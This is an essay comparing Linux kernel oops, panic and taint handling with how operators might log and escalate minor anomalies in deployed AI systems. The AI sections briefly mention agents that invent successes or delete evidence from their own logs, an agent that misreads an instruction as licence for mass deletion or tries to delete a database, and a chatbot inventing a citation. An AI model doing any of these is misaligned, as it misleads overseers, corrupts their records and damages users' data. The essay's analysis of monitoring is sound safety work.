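# Linux kernel oops and panic as a model for escalating minor anomalies in deployed AI systems

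## How the Linux kernel warns, recovers and stops

When the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, hits an error it can survive, called an "oops", it logs a report, kills one running program and carries on. When it cannot continue safely, it "panics" and stops the whole machine. Is this a good model for people who run AI systems and must decide which small anomalies to log, which to escalate and which should stop the system before several of them combine into a serious failure?

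A kernel manages a computer's memory, devices and running programs. Each running program is a process, and by default the hardware prevents code in one process from accessing memory that belongs to another process or to the kernel. To open a file, send data over a network or start another process, a process makes a request to the kernel, known as a system call, and kernel code does the work on its behalf. So when kernel code fails while handling a request, there is usually one particular process to kill.

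Kernel code serves many processes at once, and they share its internal records. Locks and reference counts coordinate this sharing. A lock lets one piece of code work on a record while any other code that needs it waits. A reference count tracks how many users an object has. Each user adds one when it starts using the object and subtracts one when it finishes, and the kernel frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. Both mechanisms depend on code finishing its work, because code that halts partway never releases its lock or lowers its count.

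### Warning, oops and panic

Kernel developers put checks throughout the code for conditions that should never arise. The milder checks trigger a warning, which means the kernel logs where the problem occurred and how the code got there, then continues without killing any process. The Linux kernel documentation's *Bug hunting* page gives an example in which rmmod, a command that removes drivers, triggered a warning at line 1108 of a source file while unloading the driver for a digital-television receiver.

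Warnings are common and repetitive. *Oops! What about a Million Kernel Oopses?* (Guo, Senna Tschudin and colleagues, 2013) studies more than 187,000 error reports that the software company Red Hat collected from Linux users between September 2012 and April 2013. The reports include warnings and more serious errors, and warnings made up the largest share for every kernel version the paper compares. In some versions, a single function produced over 90% of the warnings.

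An oops is a serious error in the kernel's own code. It typically happens when the code tries to use an invalid memory address, violates the hardware's protection rules, or fails a stricter check that developers call a BUG. The kernel logs a report much like the one for a warning, but it also kills the process the code was running for, while everything else on the machine keeps running.

A panic stops the whole machine, which prints a message and then either loops endlessly or reboots. Seth Jenkins, a researcher at Google's security team Project Zero, described it in January 2023 as the response when the kernel determines that there is "no safe way to continue execution". Early Unix, whose design Linux draws on, relied on this response for errors that its developers might otherwise have written recovery code for. A routine named panic halted the machine, and somebody shouted down the hall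 for a reboot.

### One oops, step by step

Suppose kernel code follows a null pointer, a variable that should hold a memory address but holds zero. The processor cannot complete the access, so it suspends the code and jumps to the kernel's fault handler.

The handler first checks where the fault came from. If an ordinary program, such as a browser, made the bad access in its own code, the kernel sends it a signal that normally ends it, and there is no oops. If kernel code made the access, the handler looks for recovery code, which developers supply for certain instructions where they expect faults. The kernel also makes an exception for spurious faults caused by a known defect in some AMD processors. Only a fault that fits none of these cases reaches the function page_fault_oops, where a programmer wrote in a comment that the kernel has to "terminate things with extreme prejudice".

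Most bad memory accesses on a Linux machine never cause an oops, either because they happen outside the kernel or because kernel developers planned for them.

The kernel then prints a report, using code in *linux/arch/x86/kernel/dumpstack.c*. In Linux 5.14, this code first takes a lock so that two processors that fail at the same time do not print over each other. If the same processor already holds the lock because a second oops occurred while it was handling the first, the code continues anyway. It prints the contents of the processor's registers, the list of loaded modules (pieces of code, often drivers, that the kernel can load while running) and a call trace. The call trace lists the nested function calls that led to the error, and a developer can often use it to find the faulty line.

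The text goes into a buffer in memory. A separate program, traditionally klogd, copies it from there to a log file on disk.

The kernel then sets a flag recording that an oops has happened and checks whether the oops must become a panic. If not, it discards the unfinished chain of function calls and enters make_task_dead, which calls do_exit, the function that also dismantles a process when a program finishes normally. Eric Biederman, a kernel developer, added make_task_dead to the kernel's *exit* code to separate normal exits from cases where the kernel must remove a program after something catastrophic. In a second *exit* commit, he moved the checks and repairs specific to an oops into the new function. For example, if the failed code had stopped the processor from switching to other work, make_task_dead allows switching again so that other programs on the machine can run.

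Once the process is gone, the processor runs another one, and users of other programs may notice nothing. But the kernel stopped partway through a job and skipped the cleanup it does after an ordinary failed request, so the locks the dead process held are never released and the reference counts it raised stay too high.

The recovery procedure can itself fail. If a process hits another fault while it is already exiting, trying again to dismantle it could fail in the same way. The kernel instead logs "Fixing recursive fault but reboot is needed!" and suspends the process. It then keeps running, with the recovery unfinished, until somebody restarts the machine.

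### When an oops becomes a panic at once

Biederman's commit includes a list of four conditions under which the kernel panics instead of killing the process:

- **The error struck in an interrupt handler.** This is code that runs when a device, such as a network card, demands attention. It borrows the processor from whatever process happened to be running, so killing that process would punish a bystander and leave the device's business unfinished.
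- **The victim is the idle task**, which occupies a processor that has nothing else to do.
- **The victim is init**, the first process the kernel starts and the ancestor of the others. A January 2020 patch on LKML, the Linux kernel mailing list, made the kernel panic as soon as the last thread of init exits, in order to get a usable copy of memory for later analysis.
- **The administrator has chosen to panic on every oops**, through the setting panic_on_oops.

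The first three conditions concern where the error happened, not how bad it was. The same null pointer in the same function kills one process if a text editor made the request, but stops the whole machine if init did. Without estimating the damage, Linux checks whether there is something it can remove that the rest of the system does not depend on. This check is quick but crude, because an error in a removable process may still have corrupted memory that other processes use.

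The kernel also counts its oopses and panics when they reach a limit, 10,000 by default. Jann Horn proposed this in a November 2022 patch (Openwall, 2022).

### Why Linux tries to continue

Jenkins concedes that it may look odd for the kernel, the most privileged code on the machine, to carry on when something has clearly gone wrong in memory. Jenkins attributes this choice to a debugging philosophy that "a working system is much easier to debug than a dead one".

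Until klogd has copied the error report to disk, the only record of the error is in the memory of the machine that has just failed. Guo and colleagues point out that the report can be lost if the kernel crashes before klogd copies it. For a machine too broken to accept commands, *Bug hunting* suggests copying the text from the screen by hand or photographing it, capturing it on a second machine over a serial cable, or using Kdump, a tool that recovers the message buffer from the crashed kernel's memory. The serial cable and Kdump have to be set up before the crash. If the machine keeps running after an oops, an engineer can usually just open the log.

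This argument is about diagnosis. It does not show that a machine's results are correct after an oops, so someone who cares more about those results than about finding the bug could reasonably want the machine to stop instead.

### The kernel's record of its own past

A kernel may run for months, and Guo and colleagues note that it cannot keep an unlimited history of its actions in memory. It keeps two small summaries instead and prints them in its error reports.

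The kernel keeps a count of serious errors since the machine last started. The count begins at zero, and the kernel adds one just before printing each oops, so the first oops is numbered 1.

The kernel also keeps a set of taint flags. Each flag is a single bit that records whether a certain kind of event has happened, and each has a letter that appears in reports. *Tainted kernels*, in the Linux kernel documentation, currently lists twenty. Many concern loaded code, such as P for a proprietary module and O for a module built outside the kernel's source tree. M records that a processor has reported a hardware error. The two most directly relevant to escalation are D, for an earlier oops or BUG, and W, for an earlier warning.

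An administrator can read all the flags as one number, which is the sum of a different power of two for each flag that is set. P adds 1, D adds 128, W adds 512 and O adds 4,096, so a kernel with P, W and O set shows 4,609.

A taint flag stays set until the machine restarts, even if someone removes the module that caused it, because the module may already have affected the rest of the kernel. According to the same documentation, running a tainted kernel is mostly harmless. The flag is useful later, when someone investigates a problem that the earlier event may have caused. For this reason, developers often ignore bug reports from tainted kernels and ask the reporter to reproduce the problem on an untainted one.

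Of the reports with taint information in the Red Hat collection, almost half had no taint, 28% had the W flag and 6% had the D flag. These are shares of reports, so they don't directly measure how many machines had kept running after an oops.

A flag records that a warning occurred, but not when or how many times. The counter records a little more, and Guo and colleagues used it to find missing reports that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. If a report has the number 3, a report with the number 2 ought to exist somewhere. They found 7,852 reports with a number above 1 and an identifier that allowed the check. For 51% of them, the preceding report was missing from the collection. The sample was only about 4% of the data, and a report can go missing for ordinary reasons, such as a user declining to send it.

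### Reading an oops

Here are parts of two lines from a report in the same collection, which Guo and colleagues reproduce:

```
Oops: 0002 [#3] SMP
Pid: 2452, comm: gnome-panel Tainted: G D
```

The processor's error code, 0002, means that kernel code tried to write to an address with no memory mapped to it. The number after the hash sign counts serious errors since the machine started, so this was the third. SMP means that the kernel supports several processors. The second line gives the number and name of the process that the kernel was serving at the time, gnome-panel, which draws the bar with menus and icons on a Linux desktop.

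The letters at the end are the taint flags. G means that nobody had loaded a proprietary module. D means that an oops had already happened, which agrees with the counter. (The first oops after a restart normally has no D, because the kernel sets the flag only after it has printed the report.)

Other lines of the report place the error 36 bytes into anon_vma_link, a 43-byte function. The call trace contains a series of functions that copy a process to start a new one, perhaps because the user had just clicked an icon. But the kernel put a question mark beside every entry in the trace, which means it could not confirm that those calls were under way.

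Anyone investigating this machine should look for the first report before studying the third. The kernel had already kept running after two serious errors, and either may have caused the failure in gnome-panel. These two lines are not enough to tell whether one did.

### Moving the line between continuing and stopping

Administrators can change which events stop the machine, without rebuilding the kernel. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel tries to continue after an oops if panic_on_oops is 0 and panics immediately if it is 1. The panic_on_warn setting applies to warnings and is off by default. If it is 1, the kernel panics after a single warning, as soon as it has printed the warning's location. The panic setting determines what happens after a panic. At 0 the machine loops forever, at a positive number it reboots after that many seconds, and at a negative number it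 reboots immediately. If panic_on_oops is 1 and panic is set to a reboot delay, the machine restarts itself after its first oops.

The switch that makes the kernel panic on a warning began as a debugging aid. In the commit that added it, Prarit Bhargava explained that he had repeatedly had to rebuild a kernel to do this because he wanted a crash dump, a copy of the machine's memory at that moment. Sending a new kernel to someone else's machine was not always practical. His case complicates the argument that a working system is easier to debug. A live machine keeps its logs and lets an engineer look around, but its later activity can overwrite the state around the error, which stopping immediately would preserve.

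Linux distributors differ on when an oops should become a panic, and people disagree about who should decide. Oracle's *Parameters That Control Kernel Panics* gives the default for panic_on_oops as 1, which makes the system panic after an oops, with a delay of a few seconds so that klogd can save the report. The delay preserves part of the benefit of letting the system continue. Oracle requires this setting for clusters, which are groups of machines that share a file system. If a kernel thread that the cluster needs has died, the machine must reset itself, because the other machines may be unable to tell whether it is broken or just slow.

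## What an oops leaves behind and how often it leads to worse

Oracle's setting prevents a machine from continuing after any oops, while many other Linux machines keep running. Whether it is wise to keep running depends on what the killed process leaves behind and how often that causes a second failure.

### Locks and counts that nobody restores

When a request fails partway through, a kernel function usually jumps to a few lines at its end that undo the earlier steps. These lines release locks, lower reference counts and free temporary memory, and the program that made the request gets an error code. An oops skips this cleanup because the kernel discards the chain of function calls that contains it.

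Jenkins gives an example from a bug he came across by chance. For each process, Linux provides a file that summarises the process's memory use. When a program reads this file, a kernel function takes a reference to the process and another to the record of its memory, locks that record for reading and adds up the figures. It then looks up where the first block of memory starts. If the process has no memory blocks at all, the pointer to the first one is null, and following it causes an oops. The program that was reading the file dies, and up to five things stay behind:

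- The lock on the opened file stays locked, so any later read through it hangs forever.
- The read lock on the memory record stays locked. Other programs can still read the record, but a program that needs to change it waits forever.
- The reference count of the process under examination stays one too high.
- The reference count of its memory record also stays one too high.
- The opened file's own reference count may stay too high, depending on how the program opened it.

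A leaked lock causes trouble as soon as another task needs it. A leaked reference is usually harmless at first, since the kernel only fails to free an object it could have freed. Repeated leaks are dangerous because they can overflow the reference counter. Older counters in Linux are ordinary 32-bit integers with 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible values, and *Towards Linux Kernel Memory Safety* (2017) points out that such a counter can return to zero through increments alone. The kernel may then free the object's memory while programs are still using it, which can corrupt other data or give an attacker a way into the system.

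A newer type of counter stops at its maximum instead of wrapping around. In Jenkins's example, this protected the count for the process but not the count for the memory record. Each oops leaked one reference to the memory record, so about 2^32 oopses would overflow its counter. Jenkins did this in about 8 days on a desktop machine, and he estimated that it would take over two years on a server that prints its logs to a serial console. He did not build a complete attack, but he had no doubt that one was possible.

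Kernel developers fixed this bug in October 2022, but Jenkins thought limiting how many oopses a kernel may survive was the more important change.

### Where the limit of 10,000 comes from

The message in which Horn proposed the limit includes the measurements behind it. On a machine showing a graphical desktop, one oops took about 510 microseconds. At that speed, a single thread needs about 25 days to overflow a 32-bit counter:

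2^32 × 510 microseconds ≈ 2.19 million seconds ≈ 25 days

Using more processors speeds up the overflow only by a factor of about two, because they have to take turns printing their reports. Horn and Jenkins each estimated that the overflow would take roughly 8 to 12 days on a machine with several processors. When Horn switched to a text console that displayed every report, one oops took about 45 milliseconds, which would stretch the single-threaded overflow to about six years.

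With the limit in place, the kernel panics after 10,000 oopses, which an attacker can trigger in about 5 seconds at the faster speed or seven and a half minutes at the slower one. If each oops leaks one reference, the counter is by then about 0.0002% of the way to overflow.

A much higher limit would also have protected 32-bit counters, and Horn acknowledged that one could argue for something like 2^31. He chose 10,000 partly because of an old type of lock that counts its readers in only 16 bits (65,536 values) on 32-bit machines. In a code comment, he wrote that the limit should also be high enough not to crash "a system that randomly crashes its kernel from time to time". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that 10,000 was fine, small enough to test and big enough that people who reached it "only have themselves to blame", though he would prefer a higher number.

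The oops limit is based on the size of a counter. Horn did not estimate how likely a kernel is to be sound after 10 oopses, or 100, and the limit does not protect against a single leaked lock. An oops limit for another kind of system would need a different basis.

David Laight questioned the patch because he expected a machine to run out of memory long before any 32-bit counter overflowed. Horn answered that an oops can leak a reference while the kernel frees everything the dead process had allocated, so the counter can rise without using up memory. Another participant said the outcome depends on what the process held when it failed. If it held the lock on its own memory record, the cleanup is likely to deadlock, waiting forever for a lock that nobody will release. In other cases, which he described as fairly common, the kernel can clean up the whole process.

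A developer who posts as Solar Designer found having two settings confusing and wanted panic_on_oops to accept a number instead. Horn kept the settings separate. According to Sysctl Explorer's *oops_limit*, a copy of the official documentation, a limit of 0 turns the check off and a limit of 1 has the same effect as panicking on every oops. The kernel counts all oopses since boot. xi0n (2022) suggested counting within a time window instead, in *Averting excessive oopses*, a reader comment on the Linux news site LWN.

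Horn also mentioned the more drastic option of permanently suspending the process after an oops instead of trying to dismantle it. Torvalds thought this might be better in some respects, because trying to dismantle the process after a bad oops can cause even more problems. The recovery code is part of the kernel and relies on records that the error may have damaged.

### What happened in 589 runs after an oops

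The mailing-list discussion explains how an oops can lead to something worse, but not how often it does. Yoshimura, Yamada and Kono measured this in *Is Linux Kernel Oops Useful or Not?* (2012) by fault injection, the deliberate insertion of bugs into a system. They altered the machine code of a running Linux 2.6.38 kernel, one fault at a time, to imitate 15 kinds of programming mistake, such as leaving out a check for a null pointer or copying too many bytes. After each change they ran one of six workloads, which included heavy file use, network traffic and playing a sound file, to see whether the kernel executed the faulty code and what happened if it did.

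Of the 6,738 injected faults, the kernel executed 887. Three quarters of these had no visible effect. There were 124 oopses and 10 panics. In about 10% of cases, the machine hung, misbehaved without reporting an error, or forced the virtual machine to shut down. So for every three faults that led to an oops or panic, roughly two others caused a failure that the oops mechanism did not catch.

The researchers then traced how far each of the 134 errors behind the oopses and panics had spread. They paused the processor after every instruction, marked the first wrong value, and then marked every value the kernel calculated from a marked one. They classed an error as local to the process if, by the time of the oops or panic, no marked value had reached the heap, a region of memory that different parts of the kernel can share. Otherwise they classed it as an error in shared data.

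By this test, 98 errors (73%) were local and 36 (27%) had reached shared data. The true share of local errors may be higher, because the researchers counted every doubtful case as having reached shared data.

The kind of mistake made a large difference to whether an error stayed local. *Linux can be fault-tolerant* (Yoshimura, Yamada and Kono, 2012), a set of slides from a few months earlier, breaks the 134 errors down by type. All 15 errors from missing null checks were local, while 10 of the 16 from copying too many bytes reached shared data. This makes sense because a null pointer stops the code as soon as the code follows it, whereas an oversized copy can overwrite neighbouring data before anything visibly fails.

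The team also credited the checks that kernel developers build into their code. In one test, the injected fault left interrupts off, so the processor was ignoring signals from devices. A check in a later function detected this and triggered an oops before the error could spread.

To find out what happens next, the team caused the same failures again, removed the injected fault as soon as the kernel had killed the process, and ran another workload. They did this 589 times, with different workloads after the same error. Here are the results, with the breakdown from the slides:

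| Result of the follow-up run | After a local error | After an error in shared data | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No failure | 314 | 32 | 346 |
| Deadlock | 132 | 59 | 191 |
| Another oops | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| A required process was missing | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Panic | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Continued on corrupted data | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **463** | **126** | **589** |

Something went wrong in 243 runs, or 41%. Only 10 of these failures were panics. According to the slides, all 10 were cases in which an oops immediately becomes a panic because the kernel cannot kill init or code handling an interrupt. If so, none of the 579 oopses that the kernel survived led to a later panic during the follow-up run.

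Deadlocks were far more common. Even after local errors, where no wrong value had reached the shared data, 29% of runs deadlocked because the killed process had been holding a lock. The researchers' test tracked wrong values but not which process held which lock, so many of the errors it classed as local had effects that outlasted the process.

When an error had reached shared data, the same locks helped stop it from spreading. Kernel code normally locks a shared record before changing it, so a process that corrupts a record often dies with the record still locked. Other processes that need the record get stuck before they can read the bad data. Yoshimura and colleagues therefore regard a deadlock as a fairly good outcome, and they count deadlocks along with runs without failure when they conclude that Linux behaved safely in 91% of cases. That is reasonable if wrong results are the main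 worry, but someone whose website has stopped responding would count a deadlock as a failure.

The other results were rarer. All 26 repeat oopses followed errors in shared data. Some workloads could not start because the kernel had killed a process they needed, such as the one that detects newly connected USB devices. According to the paper, the kernel kept using corrupted data in the last three runs, but the earlier slides list them as runs that stopped after detecting an error. Either way, three runs are too few to give a reliable rate.

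There are several reasons not to apply these percentages directly to a machine in use today:

- Linux 2.6.38 dates from 2011.
- The team removed each fault before the follow-up run. A real bug stays in the code and can strike again, so the experiment probably understates repeat oopses.
- The runs were short. Playing the sound file, for example, took 10 seconds. A server may run for months after an oops, which gives other programs much more time to need a leaked lock.
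- The workloads put the kernel under heavy stress, which may have exposed leaked locks sooner than ordinary use would.
- The 589 runs reuse the same 134 errors, so they are not independent.

The method has also drawn criticism. *A Methodology to Efficiently Compare Operating System Stability* (van der Kouwe, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier research which found that faults injected into a running system imitate real programming mistakes poorly. However, *Using Fault Injection to Analyze the Scope of Error Propagation in Linux* (Yoshimura, Yamada and Kono, 2013) reports a similar experiment on the older Linux 2.6.18, in which most errors also stayed within one process.

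### Evidence from newer kernels

None of the newer studies repeats the 589-run experiment. But they give examples of an error spreading after the first failure, and some suggest that the 2012 figures miss part of the damage.

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Fault Injection based Failure Analysis of three CentOS-like Operating Systems*, injected 2,870 faults into each of three Linux distributions with 4.18 or 4.19 kernels. Between 12.7% and 13.9% of the faults crashed the system or left it unresponsive. One case involved the lock on a process's memory record, the same kind of lock that stays held in Jenkins's example. A process, often the one that manages all the others, crashed without releasing this lock. The kernel then mishandled a page fault (a routine event in which a program touches memory that is not ready for use), ran out of stack space and panicked. The same fault did no harm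 on the other two distributions, and later kernel versions fixed the problem.

So a leaked lock can lead to a panic, although the 2012 experiment suggests that a hang is the more usual result.

Leaked locks also hinder recovery of a hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual machines on one computer. *Resilient Virtualized Systems Using ReHype* (2021) describes ReHype, which restarts a crashed hypervisor while keeping its virtual machines. At one stage of development, locks still held after recovery caused 82.8% of the remaining failures. The developers made ReHype track these locks and unlock them all, which raised the success rate to 95.8%. In a more demanding setup with three virtual machines running applications, the rate was 88.6%, and correcting a usage counter raised it to 92.2%.

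Resetting locks after a Linux oops would be riskier than it is in ReHype, which resets them as part of restarting the whole hypervisor. After an oops, other processes are still running, and some of them hold locks they still need. Forcibly releasing a dead process's lock could also expose a half-finished change to the processes waiting for that lock.

In the most recent study, *Where Linux Breaks Under Radiation*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2025) used a proton beam to irradiate three small computers of the kind that might fly on satellites. The computers ran Linux 5.15 or 5.0, and the researchers traced 133 failures through the kernel's logs. One was the kind of failure during cleanup that Torvalds had in mind. The radiation had apparently damaged a pointer in the list that describes a process's memory. The kernel passed over this entry several times without trouble and hit the bad pointer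 only when it took the process's memory apart. It then failed again while handling that error and logged that the machine needed a reboot.

In another case, a storage chip stopped responding, and the failure seems to have spread through six parts of the kernel. The file system switched to read-only, programs began to crash, and finally init froze. A normal restart required a file on the failed storage. This happened three times, and each time the machine got stuck and needed outside help.

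These hardware faults occurred under conditions that few computers meet, and the researchers cannot rule out that separate particles caused some of the steps. For machines like these, they recommend a panic on the first oops and a reboot after five seconds. They accept lower availability to keep corruption from spreading.

Coppik, Schwahn and colleagues (2017), in *TREKER*, looked for damage that causes no error. They injected faults into two file systems and a storage driver on Linux 4.4.25 and recorded what the faulty code wrote to memory that other parts of the kernel could see. They compared these records with those from 800 fault-free runs. In 2.75% to 10.1% of the runs that seemed to finish normally, depending on the component, the faulty code had written something different. The false alarm rate was below 1%. Some of the 346 runs without a failure in the 2012 experiment may have contained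 such hidden damage.

The same study shows that an experiment that stops early can record an oops where a panic would have followed. Recording memory writes slowed the machine, and each test had a time limit of 45 seconds. In several cases the run without recording ended in a panic, while the slower run with recording reached only an oops before time ran out.

Van der Kouwe and colleagues injected faults into Linux 3.11 and checked that each machine could accept a network connection and create a file. More than 95% of the machines that passed this check passed again after a workload. This result is less reassuring than it looks because most of the faults had first struck during startup, and the first check had already removed the worst of those. Of the 415 faults that first struck during the workload, 36% brought the system down. The researchers did not look for hidden corruption or separate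 faults that caused an oops from those that had no effect.

Ruohonen (2024), in *A Time Series Analysis of Assertions in the Linux Kernel*, counted the checks that developers write into the kernel's code, from the third release series to the sixth. Checks that can cause a panic became slightly less common, and checks that only warn by default became more common. Yoshimura's team had credited the stricter checks with stopping errors before they spread. A kernel that warns and continues is less likely to stop over something harmless, but it could let a real error spread further. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

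### What reports from users can add

Experiments use artificial bugs, so reports from real machines would be a useful check. In the Red Hat collection studied by Guo and colleagues, 6% of reports, or roughly 10,000, carry the D flag.

The 6% is the share of reports that followed an earlier error, not the chance that one oops leads to another. Estimating that chance would require following each machine from its first oops until it failed again or restarted, which the collection does not allow. Also, most of the reports are warnings, so many of the 6% are presumably warnings that followed an oops, which is hardly an escalation.

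The flags do not establish cause either. A machine with a faulty driver may log the same warning all day without one warning causing the next.

Panics are especially easy to miss in this kind of data, because a panic can stop the machine before klogd saves the report. Missing panics, other lost reports and duplicates make it impossible to tell from this collection how often an oops ends in a panic. But thousands of the reports came from kernels that had kept running after a serious error, so the situation in the 2012 experiment also arises outside the laboratory.

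### Does an oops often lead to a panic?

The available evidence suggests that an oops does not usually lead to a panic. In the only experiment that followed machines after an oops, fewer than 2% of runs ended in a panic, and those seem to have been cases where Linux could not kill the process in the first place. The case found by Xu and colleagues shows that a later panic is possible. Longer runs with the bug still in place would probably produce more of them, but no study has measured how many.

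The evidence better supports the broader claim that an oops often leads to some further failure. Of the 579 runs in which the kernel survived the oops, 233 (40%) then failed in another way, usually through a deadlock. Monitoring only for panics would miss nearly all of these failures.

The risk also depends on where the error has spread. In the follow-up runs, 32% failed after a local error and 75% after an error in shared data. When an oops happens, the kernel doesn't detect which kind of error it is. The researchers determined this by tracing every instruction, which is far too slow for a machine in use, and even then their test overlooked the locks. An administrator reading an oops report can see which function failed and which process died, but usually has to guess whether the damage was confined to that process.

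## What would count as an oops in a deployed AI system

Someone who runs an AI system faces a similar guess whenever the system does something slightly wrong and carries on. The way Linux handles its errors suggests an argument with five premises:

1. A person or a program can recognise minor anomalies as such.
2. Some minor anomalies leave damage in shared state, which means anything later work relies on, such as an AI system's stored memory, files, settings or training data.
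3. Past anomalies make a serious failure more likely, or reveal that one is likely.
4. Operators can record anomalies when they happen.
5. Stopping the system once anomalies reach a threshold returns it to a sound state.

If all five hold, operators should log minor anomalies, remember them and escalate them by rule. Escalating an anomaly means passing it to someone with more authority or moving to a stronger response.

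Part of this conclusion can hold without the rest. If stopping an AI system fails to restore it, operators still have a reason to log anomalies but little reason to stop the system at a threshold. Premise 3 can be true in two ways. In Linux, leaked references can help cause a later failure, while repeated warnings may cause nothing further but still be evidence that a driver is faulty. Either would justify keeping a count. The whole conclusion depends on premise 1, because operators can't log or count anomalies that nobody has recognised.

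Nobody seems to have published work applying the distinction between oops and panic to AI, so the argument has to combine research on kernels with research on failures in AI systems. Broader comparisons between AI and operating systems are common. *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (2023) proposed treating a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as the kernel of a new operating system, with AI agents as its programs. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses a step, carries it out with a tool such as a file editor, and reads the result before choosing the next.

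Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a much more detailed comparison in *Ring-0 by Default*. They took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in today's agents. Only 11 carried over with essentially the same meaning, and they found no counterpart for 65, including error codes, fault isolation and crash reports. They based most of these judgments on documentation and reasoning about design, not on tests.

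*AgentKernel* (2026) describes an operating system for agents that also tracks "taint", but it uses the word to mark data from untrusted sources, whereas Linux uses it to mark past events.

### What makes an anomaly minor

A minor anomaly is a departure from intended behaviour that causes no serious harm by itself and lets the system keep running. Intended behaviour is what the developer or operator wants, ideally as set out in a written specification. A rude reply is an anomaly in a customer-service chatbot, but it may be right for one that plays the villain in a game.

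A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If an agent tries to delete a company's customer database and fails only because it lacks permission, that is a near miss. It is also a minor anomaly, since the attempt did no harm and the agent kept running. An invented title in a list of film recommendations is a minor anomaly but not a near miss, because serious harm was never close.

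An incident has already caused noticeable harm or disruption, though organisations set that threshold differently. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) analysed 150 incidents in AI systems built from several interacting parts. They included a failure only if users could see its effects or it alerted the on-call engineer. Many minor anomalies would meet neither condition.

Gradual drift is a change in behaviour over time, as when a chatbot becomes slightly more willing each month to give medical advice. An oops happens at a specific time and place in the code, but with drift each answer may look acceptable, so there is no moment at which to log an error. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how risk accumulates this way over long conversations and stored memories, and how checking one reply at a time can miss it.

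### Matching the parts

The comparison works best with these counterparts:

| In Linux | In a deployed AI system |
|---|---|
| Process | One request or one agent session |
| Kernel code | The model's weights and the software around the model |
| Kernel data and locks | Stored memory, shared files, settings and training data |
| Oops report | Log entry |
| Taint flag | A lasting mark on a system that has had an anomaly |
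| Killing a process | Ending a session |
| Panic | Stopping the whole system |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce every answer. They could also go in the row for kernel data, since every session relies on them. But like kernel code, they normally stay fixed while the model is in use, so one bad conversation does not damage them. That conversation can still damage them later if the developer uses it for training.

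Researchers disagree about what the model corresponds to in an operating system. In the 2023 proposal, the model is the kernel, while Li and colleagues treat it as the processor. They also describe a scheme by Pirch and colleagues in which the model is an untrusted user and the software around it is the kernel.

What counts as an oops depends on whether the model is treated as an ordinary program or as kernel code. Linux reports an oops when kernel code fails, not when a program gives a wrong answer. If the model is only a program, an invented citation is not an oops, just as a wrong total in a spreadsheet is not. The table treats the model as kernel code working on behalf of one session, because the same weights serve every user and a flaw in them can affect everyone.

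On this mapping, AI systems can have something very close to an oops. Suppose an agent has to change a customer's address in three databases. After the second change, a tool returns an error that the surrounding software cannot handle, so the software logs it and ends the session. Other sessions continue, but the third database still has the old address, much as a killed Linux process can leave a lock held or a count too high. Li and colleagues found no general mechanism in agents for undoing the finished steps of an interrupted task.

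The mapping is weaker when an agent has already done something that ending its session cannot undo, such as sending an email. Killing a Linux process cannot recall an email either, but the kernel only has to keep the machine sound, while the person running an agent also cares about the email.

In Linux, a fault handler writes the oops report, not the code that failed, but an agent's log is often a transcript that the agent can edit with its own tools. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, add that ordinary programs have no goals and so cannot strategically conceal a failure, while agents under pressure can invent successes or delete evidence from logs.

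An agent's error is also harder to reproduce. Kernel developers can ask someone to reproduce a fault on an untainted kernel, but an agent may take different steps when given the same input twice. If the error does not recur, the developer cannot conclude that its cause is gone.

### Why most AI errors trip no check

The kernel detects an oops when an operation triggers a hardware fault or a check written by a developer fails. Either way, the result is yes or no, is immediate, and needs no interpretation. Steinder and Franke call failures in classical operating systems "detectable and objective".

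Some AI errors are like this. To use a tool, an agent has to write a request in a set format, and software can reject a request that does not match. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) examines what agents do after hardware faults corrupt a model's output. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-turn tasks, most runs with a malformed tool request failed, even though software can detect such an error at once. Agents still completed the task correctly in 3.3% to 25.9% of these runs. Some noticed that the change they wanted had not happened, and others compared their request with the required format.

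A correctly formatted request can also be for the wrong action. Steinder and Franke give the example of an agent that takes "clean up old records" as permission for a mass deletion. The database would accept the command without an error. In 22% of Paul and Nandy's incidents, the output was valid in form but wrong in meaning.

Judgement is the only way to identify errors like these. Somebody has to compare what the system did with what the specification requires, and people can disagree about what a specification in ordinary language means. Companies often give this job to another language model, which can also make mistakes.

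Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, set out mathematically what a count of failures requires. They want to bound the probability that a system's next session will contain a kind of failure that testers have not seen before. Their method needs two functions:

- fail(A) is 1 if the output A contains a failure and 0 if it does not.
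- unseen(A, H) is 1 if the failure in A is of a kind that does not appear in H, the set of earlier failed outputs, and 0 otherwise.

The output of session t then counts as a new kind of failure if

fail(A_t) × unseen(A_t, H_{t−1}) = 1

The statistics can't be applied until someone can evaluate both functions. For kernel oopses, this takes almost no work. The trap or failed check determines the value of the first. The oops report names the kernel function and the position within it, which roughly determines the second, since two oopses at the same place probably have the same cause. For most AI behaviour, a person or a model has to evaluate both. The method can use a language model's labels in place of some human ones, but it allows for the model's errors and still needs some labels from a reliable source.

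The kernel's advantage over a deployed AI system is only a matter of degree. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how developers find and fix kernel bugs, notes that correct kernel behaviour depends on rules about locks, reference counts and memory that developers have rarely written down. A faulty repair can break one of these rules and silently corrupt data. The oops mechanism also missed many failures in the 2012 fault-injection experiment.

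Premise 1 therefore holds fairly well for errors that a coded check can catch, but for other errors it holds only if somebody looks at the behaviour and judges it correctly.

### Five cases

None of the following cases causes serious harm or stops the system. None is strictly an oops either, but the reasons differ.

#### An invented citation in a discarded chat

A user asks a chatbot for sources on medieval farming. The chatbot invents a journal article, and the user closes the chat without relying on it.

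An invented citation in a chat is a minor anomaly and a local error, meaning that its effects disappear when the session ends. When no check fails, it is neither an oops nor a warning. It can look just like a real citation, and the transcript alone may not show that it was invented. If the operator ran a program that looked up each citation in a library catalogue, the program could produce a warning and let the chat continue. Ending the session would achieve little, because the user can ask again.

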